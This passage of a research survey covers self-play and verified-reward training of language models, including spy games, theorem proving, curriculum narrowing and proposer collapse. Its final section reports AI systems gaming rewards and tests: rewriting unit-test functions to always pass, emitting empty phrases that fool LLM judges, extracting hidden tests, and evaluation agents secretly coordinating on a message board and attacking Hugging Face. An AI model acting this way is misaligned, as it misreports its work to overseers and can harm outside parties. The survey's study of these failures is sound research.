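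SpyRL also includes the control that Vision-Zero lacked, in which Wang, Shi and colleagues updated the writing and the voting together in every epoch. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 53.1, and the average over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 42.4 to 35.3. Alternation raised that average to 50.8, so training two skills can't by itself explain the gain. The researchers suggest that inexperienced voters mislead the writers, whose output then gets worse and gives the voters poorer examples to learn from. Training one side at a time lets the voters improve before the writers rely on them.

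The size of the drop is surprising, though, because SPIRAL and Absolute Zero both update their two roles together and improve. Joint training might be particularly unstable in SpyRL, where the writers' reward comes entirely from the voters, or the joint run may have been poorly configured. The tables give one figure per setting and no spread between runs, so they don't show which explanation is right.

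It is also unclear which schedule produced the gains. The main text describes strict alternation between the stages, while the appendix describes switching stages based on accuracy, with the same thresholds as Vision-Zero. If strict alternation produced the gains, monitoring accuracy may be unnecessary.

The alternating run also plateaued. It gained 11.3 points, 10 of them in the first 40 epochs and only 0.7 in the last 40. Alternation let the model level off at a higher score. That score could be close to the most a model of this size can reach with this game, or a longer run could improve further or decline.

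Human as well as automatic judges found that SpyRL improved the model's writing. Ten PhD students compared stories from several models without knowing which model wrote each one, and ranked SpyRL's above the untrained model's in 80% of cases on one set of prompts and 85% on another. However, training on mathematics could hurt the model's writing, which a reward confined to the maths game doesn't measure. After that training, the model's stories beat the untrained model's in only 40.9% of GPT-4o's comparisons, and its summaries also lost more often than they won.

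Like Vision-Zero, SpyRL needed the running averages for each role. Without them, its mean score over seven benchmarks was 37.5, compared with 41.4 before training and 50.4 for the full system.

### Material from outside the loop

Both spy games start from pictures or documents that the model did not produce, which protects them from some of the failures seen in proposer-solver training. For example, the players can't fill the training pool with programs that have no definite output, and the supply of tasks doesn't depend on a proposer continuing to generate new ones. Success in these games is therefore only indirect evidence that alternation would help a system like Absolute Zero or R-Zero.

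Other researchers have brought outside material into self-play without alternating the reward. R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, shows the proposer human-written examples. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) runs self-play in an environment built on a corpus of documents. Such material can suggest what the proposer should ask, whereas a verifier only checks the answers. A loop with perfect verification could therefore still run short of useful tasks, as Pu and colleagues' did, and one with plenty of documents could still reward wrong answers.

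Vision-Zero gives some idea of how much the training images matter, because Wang, Liu and colleagues used three kinds with the same game. The average gain in visual mathematics and logic was nearly the same for all three. On InfoVQA, which asks questions about infographics, the model trained on charts, which resemble infographics, improved from 82.3 to 86.5, while those trained on rendered scenes and real-world images scored 82.5 and 82.3.

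### An exact verifier every few steps

In the spy games, the verified stage trains a different skill from the unverified one, so it never directly corrects a bad clue or summary. Egashira and colleagues ran a more direct test on their decimal arithmetic task. They alternated a faulty verifier with an exact one while the model kept practising the same kind of problem, using the exact verifier every ten steps or every two. The experiment involves no self-play, but it shows how much occasional verification can repair.

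Exact verification on one step in ten was mostly enough to correct for the planted errors that had caused a plateau. Accuracy rose more slowly than with exact verification on every step, but it no longer levelled off at the earlier low level.

A small amount of verification can have a large effect because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same problem. Once every answer contains a rewarded word such as "Certainly", the faulty verifier scores them all equally, so the nine steps in ten that use it change nothing. The tenth step compares the answers on correctness alone. A 500-step run therefore has 50 useful steps, which cover 3,200 of its 32,000 problems.

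When the planted error had caused a collapse, using the exact verifier on one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, but using it on every second step stopped it.

The earlier four-answer example suggests why. There, a wrong answer containing "python" gets +0.58 from the faulty verifier and −0.58 from the exact one. With one exact step in ten, the wrong answer's average advantage is still +0.46. With one in two, it is zero, while the right answer averages +1.15. (In a real run, the mix of answers changes after every update, so these averages describe only the starting point.)

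The same reasoning applies to self-play with an agreement reward. In the round(2.5) example, when the majority answer is wrong, the agreement reward and the executor produce exactly opposite updates. If steps alternated between the two, the model would learn nothing about rounding, so the executor would have to score more than half of the steps, though it wouldn't need to score any if the majority were right. The amount of verification needed therefore depends on how often the model's majority answer is wrong, and finding that out requires verification too.

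Egashira and colleagues tested only two frequencies, so for the error that caused collapse, the minimum frequency needed to prevent it lies between one step in ten and one in two. They repeated their main experiments with three seeds but don't mention repeating the alternation experiments. Still, nine faulty steps in a row were too many when the error caused collapse, and Vision-Zero's settings allow up to twenty rounds in the clue stage before a forced change. The clue reward is probably much less harmful than a reward for writing "python", but a model that learned to exploit it could drift far before the next verified stage.

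Preventing the collapse usually didn't remove the planted habit. In most cases, the models learned to do the arithmetic properly but still included the trigger, so the faulty verifier ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. The exact verifier scores only the final number, so if every answer in a group contains the trigger, comparing them gives the model no reason to drop it. An unnecessary "Certainly" is harmless, but alternation would also preserve a harmful habit as long as the final answers stayed correct.

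## Long training runs and why they level off

SpyRL may have levelled off because its reward was unreliable, since nothing in the system checked the players' writing directly. A proof checker rules out this explanation because it accepts only valid proofs. If self-play on theorems still levels off, there must be another cause, most plausibly the tasks or how the solver learns from them.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues trained a theorem prover for about 200 rounds, much longer than most earlier proposer-solver experiments. They argue that earlier systems stalled because the proposer learned to write artificially complicated theorems, which earned it reward without helping the solver. Their system adds a third role to prevent this.

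### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

The goal was to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323, written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs. Most began as school, competition or undergraduate problems that software translated into Lean. The solver, the proposer and the Guide, which grades the proposer's tasks, were separate copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on Lean proofs.

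Each round works as follows:

1. For every target theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes one related theorem that should be easier.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on the following reward, rescaled within each batch:

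proposer's reward = solve-rate reward × Guide's score

The solve-rate reward is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. It drops to zero if every attempt fails, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The Guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and complexity of the conclusion runs from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score becomes zero.

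Suppose that the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and that the Guide gives it a relevance of 4 and finds nothing untidy. The Guide score is then 7, and the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. If the same theorem ended in a choice between several unrelated statements, the reward would be zero. Even a theorem with no relevance gets a Guide score of 3 if it is tidy.

### Estimating the ceiling

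Bailey and colleagues track the cumulative solve rate, which is the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once. To estimate where it is heading, they fit an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the number of answers generated so far, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the number of answers at which the run has covered half the distance from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When B is 1, covering 90% of the distance takes nine times as many answers as covering half of it.

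The fitted ceiling for the full system is 67.1%, reported as 7% higher than the ceiling for the best version of plain reinforcement learning tested on the same targets. Self-play passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. After 6.3 million answers, it had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the prover with four attempts at each. That comparison favors the smaller model, which had trained on these theorems and made more than a thousand attempts at each.

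To test the fit, they repeated it on 100 random halves of the data points from the run. The estimated ceilings had a standard deviation of 1.1%, so they advise caution about differences smaller than that. This standard deviation measures the uncertainty of fitting a curve to one run, and a second training run could differ by more.

A cumulative rate also can't fall, so it would hide a collapse. A better check is the share of targets the current solver could prove within eight attempts, which rose steadily. Both measures use the theorems the model trained on, so neither shows how well it would do on new ones.

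### Correct proofs of useless theorems

The researchers then removed or changed parts of the system. The table shows what happened to the targets and to the supply of tasks.

| Version | Result on the targets | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% | Similar in form to the targets |
| No Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% | Over 80% end in either-or conclusions |
| Proposer never trained | Worse than without the Guide, better than plain reinforcement learning | Fewer and fewer useful to the solver |
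| No Guide, and proposer not shown the targets | No better than plain reinforcement learning | Many that are hard but solvable |
| Solver trained with CISPO, a method related to GRPO | Same ceiling as CISPO without self-play | Solver nearly always succeeds or always fails |

Without the Guide, the proposer began writing many more solvable theorems after about four million answers, but the solver didn't prove more targets as a result. The new theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", often with many parts. Fewer than 10% of the targets look like this. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. (One passage of the paper puts the final share of either-or conclusions near 100%.)

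The reward formula may explain why this form earns the proposer a higher reward. Proving "A or B or C" only requires proving one part. If the proposer puts one provable statement among several that are false or very hard, some of the solver's attempts will fail because they try to prove the wrong part. This lowers the success rate, which raises the proposer's reward. Lean correctly accepts the proofs that succeed, but finding the provable part of an arbitrary list is poor practice for the target theorems. Chen and Li's network model of theorem proving leaves out this risk because its proposer doesn't learn.

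At this scale, however, the useless tasks did limited damage, mostly by wasting effort. The version without the Guide still did much better than plain reinforcement learning, and its fitted ceiling was only 1.6 points below the full system's. That gap is about as large as its own uncertainty if each ceiling is uncertain by 1.1 points. The full system's lead throughout training is stronger evidence that the Guide helped, but part of that lead came before the either-or theorems took over, so they can't explain all of it.

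Showing the proposer the targets mattered more. Two versions trained the proposer without a Guide, so neither had any check on task quality. The version whose proposer saw the targets reached 65.5%, while the other gained nothing over plain reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit of self-play in this experiment therefore came from aiming the tasks at particular unsolved problems.

Keeping the proposer fixed prevents it from learning to exploit its reward. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, used a fixed Gemini model to write the variants. But the solver soon masters the kinds of theorem that a fixed proposer tends to write. Training then continues on the targets alone, much as Pu and colleagues' solver had to reuse old tasks when few new ones qualified.

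In the CISPO version, the solver's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell quickly, and it began to give nearly the same answer on every attempt. It therefore proved a theorem either almost every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had nothing to learn from. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could still work with a bonus for entropy or a penalty for moving away from the base model.

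### A judgement that Lean can't make

Lean can't check whether a theorem is relevant or needlessly complicated, so the remedy relies on a language model, the Guide, to judge this. It also relied on the researchers, who did a long trial run, read the proposer's theorems, and told the Guide to mark down the faults they found. The final instructions explicitly mention either-or conclusions, so the low share of such conclusions in the full run shows that the Guide enforced this instruction. The low share is weaker evidence that the theorems were good in other ways.

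A short program could have counted the "or"s instead, but only after someone had noticed the fault, and a proposer penalised for one kind of padding may start producing another. The Guide's judgement of relevance would be much harder to replace with a rule.

The proposer could also learn to exploit the Guide. The Guide's average score was high throughout, which may mean that the theorems remained good or that the proposer had learned to write theorems that scored well regardless of quality. The stable length of the conclusions is evidence against gross exploitation. For the last 300 targets that the solver proved, the related tasks were suitable for training more often as the solver got closer to proving the target. Bailey and colleagues say this is what one would expect if the tasks helped, but a solver that was improving for other reasons would also start to prove more of the related tasks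 before it proved the target.

The Guide didn't change during training. The researchers expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, where the kind of task that helps the solver may change as it improves.

### ANCORA and a proposer that stops writing valid tasks

Either-or theorems were valid tasks, but when valid outputs are rare, a proposer can fail at an earlier stage. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained one three-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver, using Verus, the program verifier that Wilf and colleagues used. Before any training on Verus, the model solved 0.4% of the Dafny2Verus problems in a single attempt.

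If one output in 256 is valid, about 97% of groups of eight contain no success and give no training signal. Yang argues that the few remaining groups make learning unstable. Each one pushes the model away from the seven failures it happened to include, and the optimiser's momentum keeps pushing in that direction for about ten more steps. This could make valid outputs even rarer and reduce the signal further. Yang presents this as a plausible mechanism and doesn't claim to prove that it must lead to collapse.

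ANCORA has several safeguards. Before the main run, the model trains on its own verified outputs, starting from a small set of examples from larger models. This raises its score to 26.6%. New specifications enter the task pool only if they differ from the existing ones and the solver has satisfied them at least once. The proposer writes each new specification as a variation on an existing one, and in the main run it worked from the original, curated specifications. The proposer earns a reward of 1 if exactly one of the solver's eight attempts succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

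The full run reached 81.5% on Dafny2Verus, compared with 65.6% for Wilf and colleagues' system, or 74.3% when Yang used their prompt format. Both systems had trained on the test specifications. The ablations all start from the same 26.6%:

| Version | Accuracy on Dafny2Verus |
|---|---|
| Full system | 38.6% at step 99, 81.5% at the end |
| Only the solver's outputs update the model | 36.9% at step 99, plateau by step 300, 14.4 points behind at step 499 |
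| Only the proposer's outputs update the model | Below 26.6% by step 400 |
| Different proposer reward and different rule for choosing specifications to build on | 51.3% at step 400, 12% by step 1,999 |

When only the solver's outputs counted, the model improved normally and then stalled, which suggests that training the proposer helped later on. The proposer still changed somewhat, because the two roles share parameters. When only the proposer's outputs counted, its tasks became impossible or trivial. The run in the bottom row climbed steeply and then collapsed. Yang doesn't attribute the collapse to either the proposer's reward or the rule for choosing specifications, because both differed from the main run.

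Three runs gave a better-controlled comparison of rules for choosing which specifications to build on. In two of them, the system chose specifications by their average past reward, weighted toward recent results. Between steps 200–300 and steps 400–500, the share of the proposer's outputs that were valid fell from 54% to 18% in one run and from 71% to 17% in the other. Most of the rejected outputs had no clause stating what the program must achieve, and some contained the program they were supposed to ask for. In the third run, where a specification kept credit for its best past results, the valid share rose from 57% to 66%.

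In the third run, the proposer's outputs lost variety instead, with entropy falling from 1.13 to 0.046 in 530 steps. Entropy fell more slowly in the main run, from 1.44 to 0.23 by step 2,245. Accuracy in that run stayed between 80.5% and 82.0% over the last 500 steps, even though the task pool had grown from 436 specifications to 1,258 by step 1,500. A growing supply of new, solvable tasks evidently wasn't enough to keep the model improving.

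The final model's answers suggest one reason for the plateau. Of the 74 problems from another benchmark, MBPP, it solved 30 in all 100 attempts, 40 in none, and only four in some. A model trained with GRPO learns only from problems where some attempts succeed and others fail. These results come from single runs of one small model, and Yang says only that the loss of variety may have contributed to the plateau.

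### Measuring how tasks narrow

The most detailed measurements of task variety come from R-Zero, which uses a majority vote as its answer key instead of a rule-based verifier. With either method, the proposer has a similar incentive to repeat the kinds of tasks that have earned it reward, because that reward depends mainly on how the solver performs.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, grouped problems from the MATH training set by meaning into 128 clusters, which roughly correspond to topics. The table shows how three proposers' tasks were spread across these clusters. Prism is Mishra's modified version of R-Zero. The last column converts each distribution's entropy into the number of equally common topics that would have the same entropy.

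| Proposer | Topics used, of 128 | Share of tasks in the ten largest topics | Equivalent number of equal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61.2% | 31 |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% | 13 |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% | 56 |

R-Zero's proposer covered fewer topics than the untrained model. The proposer's largest cluster held 951 questions, nearly all of which asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. R-Zero penalises repeated wording within a batch, but changing a polynomial avoids most of that penalty.

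Prism rewards the proposer for visiting neglected topics:

reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × e^(−visits to the topic ÷ average visits per topic))

Prism multiplies the difficulty score by 6 for a topic the proposer has never visited, by 2.8 for one with an average number of visits, and by 1 for one with fifty times the average. It averages 52.5 across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero.

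It isn't clear how much of this comes from variety. Prism also starts each new proposer from the latest solver, and its difficulty score is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree, compared with 50% for R-Zero. Majority answers are more likely to be right at 75%, so better answer keys could explain part of the gain. On MATH-500, which Mishra used for the ablations, Prism's lead is 1.4 points, or about seven questions. When Mishra changed the 5 in the formula to 1 or 8, Prism scored below R-Zero. The coverage figures use the same clusters as the reward, which Mishra acknowledges as a limitation.

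Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that R-Zero's tasks narrow early, mostly between the first and second of five iterations. The solver's average agreement on new tasks jumped from 50% to 86% with a four-billion-parameter model and from 71% to 92% with an eight-billion-parameter model. In this version, tasks with more than 70% agreement earn no reward, so the proposer had settled on questions that were mostly too easy. A measure of repeated wording hardly changed, so it did not detect the narrowing.

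Their remedy blocks a new random 15% or 25% of the vocabulary for each batch the proposer writes, so the proposer can't rely on one template. With 25% blocked, word overlap between questions roughly halved, and the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct kinds of question there are, was about 15 higher. R-Zero's reward already penalises word overlap, but the Vendi score, unlike Mishra's coverage figures, was not part of the reward.

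The effect on the solver depended on the model's size. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | 15% blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The larger model's 4.4-point gain is less certain than it looks, because about two fifths of it comes from one benchmark, AMC, where R-Zero's score has a standard error of 7.7 points.

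Dineen and colleagues also tested whether variety helps when the answers are right. They kept only the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs for which GPT-5-mini independently reached the same answer as the answer key, then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the more varied set averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on R-Zero's. GPT-5-mini can make mistakes too, but this experiment comes closest of any here to separating the effect of task variety from that of correct answers.

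### Does progress require new information?

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for these plateaus. They treat a self-play loop as a way of producing training data, and argue that it keeps working only if each round's data contain more learnable information than the last round's.

They define learnable information by asking for the shortest complete description of the data. The description has two parts, a model P that captures the patterns and whatever remains unpredictable once P is known. The best model P* minimises

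length of P + average of log(1 ÷ P(data))

The length of P* measures the learnable information, called epiplexity. The second term, computed for P*, measures what still looks random. The definition includes only models within a fixed limit on size and computing time, so a large model can find order in data that looks random to a small one.

A very short model can predict every item in a sequence of a thousand zeros. A thousand coin tosses also need only a short model, because there is no pattern to describe, but each toss remains unpredictable. There is little to learn from either sequence. A thousand multiplication problems with their answers need a longer model that includes a method for multiplying, which makes the answers fully predictable.

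Self-play can't add information in the ordinary sense when the tasks, solutions and verdicts all come from one model's parameters. Liu and colleagues argue that the solver can still gain something usable because its computing power is limited. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. A proposer can therefore use little computation to set a problem that takes the solver much more to solve, and the solver can learn from solving it. If the gap is too large, the task looks like noise to the solver and teaches it nothing.

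Some researchers conclude that progress lasts only if improvements in the solver carry over to the proposer and verifier, the model's capacity grows, and the system seeks outside information.

The theorem-proving runs support the last of these most clearly. Self-play gave no advantage until the proposer saw the target theorems, which people had originally written as mathematics problems. ANCORA also builds on curated specifications, and Prism takes its map of topics from a human-written collection. But Bailey and colleagues' system drew its information from a fixed set of 3,323 theorems, the same ones that plain reinforcement learning used. Using existing problems better raised the performance ceiling without a continuing search for new sources.

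The case for the other two requirements is weaker. Bailey and colleagues kept the model's size fixed, and it was still proving new targets after 200 rounds. Its progress was slowing, and a larger model might level off at a higher point, but they didn't test one. They also kept the solver's and proposer's parameters separate and never updated the Guide, so the solver's improvements affected the proposer only through the proposer's reward. Prism copies the solver directly into the proposer. This lowered the MATH-500 score by 0.5 points when used alone and raised it by 0.6 when combined with the reward for neglected topics. Both changes are too small to mean much on 500 questions.

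Dineen and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test because they measured epiplexity, the learnable information in the questions. Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised epiplexity by about 35%. The larger solver did better, which fits the argument, but the smaller one ended 1.8 points below ordinary R-Zero, even though its tasks had also become more varied. More learnable information therefore doesn't guarantee a better solver.

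One reason may be that the definition doesn't take into account what the information is for. A solver can learn patterns from a long series of either-or theorems, such as how to spot the provable part, but these patterns may be of no use on the targets. The proposer that never saw the targets supplied plenty of difficult, solvable theorems, and the solver trained on them without getting further. Tasks seem to need to be learnable to be useful, but these runs suggest that relevance to the goal matters at least as much.

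### Plateaus on fixed problem sets

RLVR without a proposer levels off too. Before adding self-play, Bailey and colleagues tried three methods on the 3,323 theorems and tuned each method's learning rate. CISPO did worst because its outputs lost their variety. Expert iteration, which stops practising a theorem after sixteen successful proofs, came close to the best method but eventually found almost no new proofs to learn from. The best method, which they later used for the solver, learned only from theorems proved in at most half of the attempts.

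Even with that rule, plain reinforcement learning never proved 1,346 of the theorems in four million attempts, about 1,200 per theorem. A verifier doesn't help with a problem if every attempt fails, and more practice on the solved problems eventually adds little. Yang cites analyses suggesting that RLVR often makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, without extending the range of problems it can solve at all.

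Models also lose variety without self-play. Dineen and colleagues trained a model on a fixed set of school mathematics problems with known answers, and its entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 in 100 steps. Blocking a random 5% of the vocabulary kept entropy nearly four times as high at the end, but accuracy was about the same, so preserving variety does not always help, at least over so short a run.

Self-written problems can raise the plateau. Mishra cites *Beyond Pass@1* (Liang and colleagues, August 2025) as showing that self-play on synthesised variations of problems can keep RLVR improving for longer. In the theorem-proving run, for example, the solver used related theorems as stepping stones and proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that plain reinforcement learning had failed to prove, or about 130. This figure somewhat overstates the advantage of self-play, which had generated eight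 million answers by then. A second run of plain reinforcement learning would probably also have proved a few theorems that the first one missed by chance.

Some of the remaining theorems may have no proof, so it is uncertain how much further any method could go. Translating a problem into Lean can introduce errors that make it false. The researchers discarded theorems that a prover could disprove and those that GPT 5 mini judged unsolvable, but kept those it was unsure about.

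## Recorded cases of models exploiting verified rewards

A false theorem wastes a solver's time but can't earn a reward, because Lean rejects every attempt to prove it. Few verifiers outside formal mathematics are this strict. Researchers have recorded models earning reward, or high test scores, by exploiting answer checkers, test programs and the computers that run the tests. Almost all of these cases come from ordinary RLVR or from evaluations of finished models, where people chose the tasks. The few self-play cases mostly involve the proposer's choice of task.

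### Exploiting the task

The two clearest self-play cases, described in earlier sections, are the either-or theorems in Bailey and colleagues' runs and the programs with no definite output in Pu and colleagues' ungated runs. Lean and Python checked the answers to these tasks as designed, but the tasks weren't worth solving.

A proposer can exploit the reward more directly when it also writes the check. If one model writes both programs and their unit tests, it can earn reward with tests that any program passes. *Code-A1* (2026) describes this risk and a guard against it, which is to hide the candidate programs from the model while it writes the tests. But tests written without seeing the code are worse at finding its particular faults.

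*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with the same risk by changing the reward. Rewarding a test only for accepting correct programs favours tests that accept everything. The proposed reward is in effect the share of correct programs that pass the test minus the share of wrong programs that pass it, which is Youden's J again. A test that accepts everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that accepts every correct program and a fifth of the wrong ones scores 0.8. But identifying the correct programs requires trusted tests for every task, which a proposer that invents its own tasks doesn't have.

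In Explorer-Zero, Liu and colleagues give the proposer no reward for tasks that are malformed or that the system can't check for completion. This removes the incentive to write broken tasks, but a well-formed task with a lenient check still passes this filter.

### Exploiting the form of an answer

Rule-based checkers for mathematics compare the model's final answer with a reference answer, and they often reject a right answer written in another form. For example, a checker may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers against GPT-4o's judgements, which agreed closely with those of human annotators. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of right answers. They rejected about 22% of right answers on a harder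 set of problems and more than 40% on science questions. The share of right answers rejected also rose as the models being checked became stronger. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the answer or the reference as the main cause of these wrong rejections.

Rejecting correct answers gives researchers a reason to replace the rules with a language model, which a policy can exploit, though the rejections themselves aren't exploitation. Huang and colleagues kept the rules and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck any answer the rules rejected. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks with this hybrid verifier, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone.

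The researchers then fine-tuned the second-opinion model to judge answers better. Among answers the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and it made fewer false acceptances. But it did worse when used in training. After about 450 iterations the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades for a sample of 1,000 questions did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character or a long run of meaningless text. The rules still rejected these answers, but the second-opinion model accepted them, and in this arrangement its acceptance overrides the rules' rejection.

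A verifier that gave its verdict directly, without writing out its reasoning first, was much harder to fool. Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers with thirteen kinds of empty or manipulative answer. In the main categories they report, these answers fooled the direct verifier at most 1.1% of the time and the fine-tuned verifier up to 35% of the time. When they used the direct verifier in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

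The original second-opinion model was also easy to fool, accepting more than 20% of the fake answers in four of the six categories. Yet the policy never exploited this flaw in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find it, in which case a stronger policy might have. A run without exploitation is therefore only limited evidence that the verifier is sound.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar flaw in a much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which compared each answer with a reference during an ordinary RLVR run. The policy collapsed into writing only stock opening phrases, which the judge accepted as correct. The collapse was easy to notice because responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

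They then gave ten such empty responses to a range of judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
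| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B judge | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A larger judge was not always safer, as the two Qwen models show. Zhao and colleagues made the retrained judge by adding the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 graded examples. It still agreed closely with human graders on normal answers. The graded examples already provided much of the protection, since a judge trained on them alone accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses in this test. On another set of questions, though, that judge accepted some empty responses about 11% of the time, while the retrained judge accepted none more than 3% of the time.

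These tests used a fixed list of responses, whereas a policy in training keeps generating new ones. Low acceptance rates on the list show that the judge resists known exploits, but a policy might still find others.

### Exploiting the verifier program

Stock phrases can earn reward from a language model grader but not from unit tests, though a model with enough access can change the tests themselves. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied this in ordinary RLVR with two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. The models worked on medium and hard LeetCode problems, earning 0.5 if their code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. Wu and Tang deliberately let the models overwrite the function that ran the tests, but never prompted them to do so.

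Both models went through the same three stages in all five random seeds. In roughly the first ten steps, they replaced the tests in many answers, but with real checks that their own code failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success, so around step 20 the exploitation appeared to be fading. After about step 25, they began replacing the tests again, with versions that always passed.

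By the end of training, Phi-4-mini overwrote the tests on 99.9% of held-out problems when it had access to them, and Llama did so on 78.9%. When Wu and Tang removed that access, the models solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems. When trained without access, the same models solved 15.2% and 6.8%, so learning the exploit also left them worse at the skill the reward was meant to train.

Wu and Tang attribute the return of the exploit to the models earning too little reward from honest solutions. When they switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to overwriting tests, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. When they limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, the exploit returned sooner in both models.

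Difficulty may matter partly because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If one of sixteen answers gets full reward by replacing the tests and the other fifteen only compile, the exploit's advantage is about +3.9. If seven of those fifteen instead earn full reward by solving the task, the exploit's advantage is only +1, the same as theirs.

To reduce the exploitation, Wu and Tang used the model's internal activations to estimate how strongly each answer was associated with taking shortcuts, and lowered the reward of answers that scored above their group's average. The rates fell to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama. (The paper says the activations came from the end of the prompt, but they presumably came from the end of the answer, because activations at the end of the prompt would be identical for every answer to a question.) Penalising answers that Claude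 4.5 Haiku judged to be exploiting the evaluator was simpler and worked nearly as well, with rates of 31.6% and 23.6%.

Neither remedy comes close to removing the exploit, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests would be simpler. Models trained without that access overwrote the tests on only 2.5% and 1.9% of problems when they later received it.

Reward exploitation can carry over to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to exploit their reward under RLVR also did so on LeetCode problems. Among the answers that passed the visible tests, 14% were cheats for one Qwen model and 10% for two others. The rates were lower than on an easier programming benchmark, which seems at odds with Wu and Tang's finding that hard problems encourage exploitation. The proposed explanation is that harder problems also make cheating harder, whereas Wu and Tang's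 models could overwrite a test equally easily on any problem.

Coding agents also exploit scoring programs when they are not being trained. *SpecBench* (2026) reports exploitation rates of roughly 70–84% for three agents on Kernel-Bench, a set of code-optimisation tasks, and lower rates on a second set. The gap between the measured score and real performance widened as the agents took more steps. Having the agents criticise their own work reduced the average rate on Kernel-Bench from 78.5% to about 60% in two versions of the method but had no effect in two others. The reduction appeared at a trigger setting of 0.15 but not at 0.1 or 0.2, so chance may account for some of it.

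### Exploiting the test environment

An agent that works on a computer may be able to reach files, networks and other machines besides the test program. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids as cheating. Sol's attempts included extracting information about hidden tests and finding concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

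METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
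| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model.

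A larger incident followed in July 2026, again during an evaluation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent breaks into software and retrieves a hidden string, the flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

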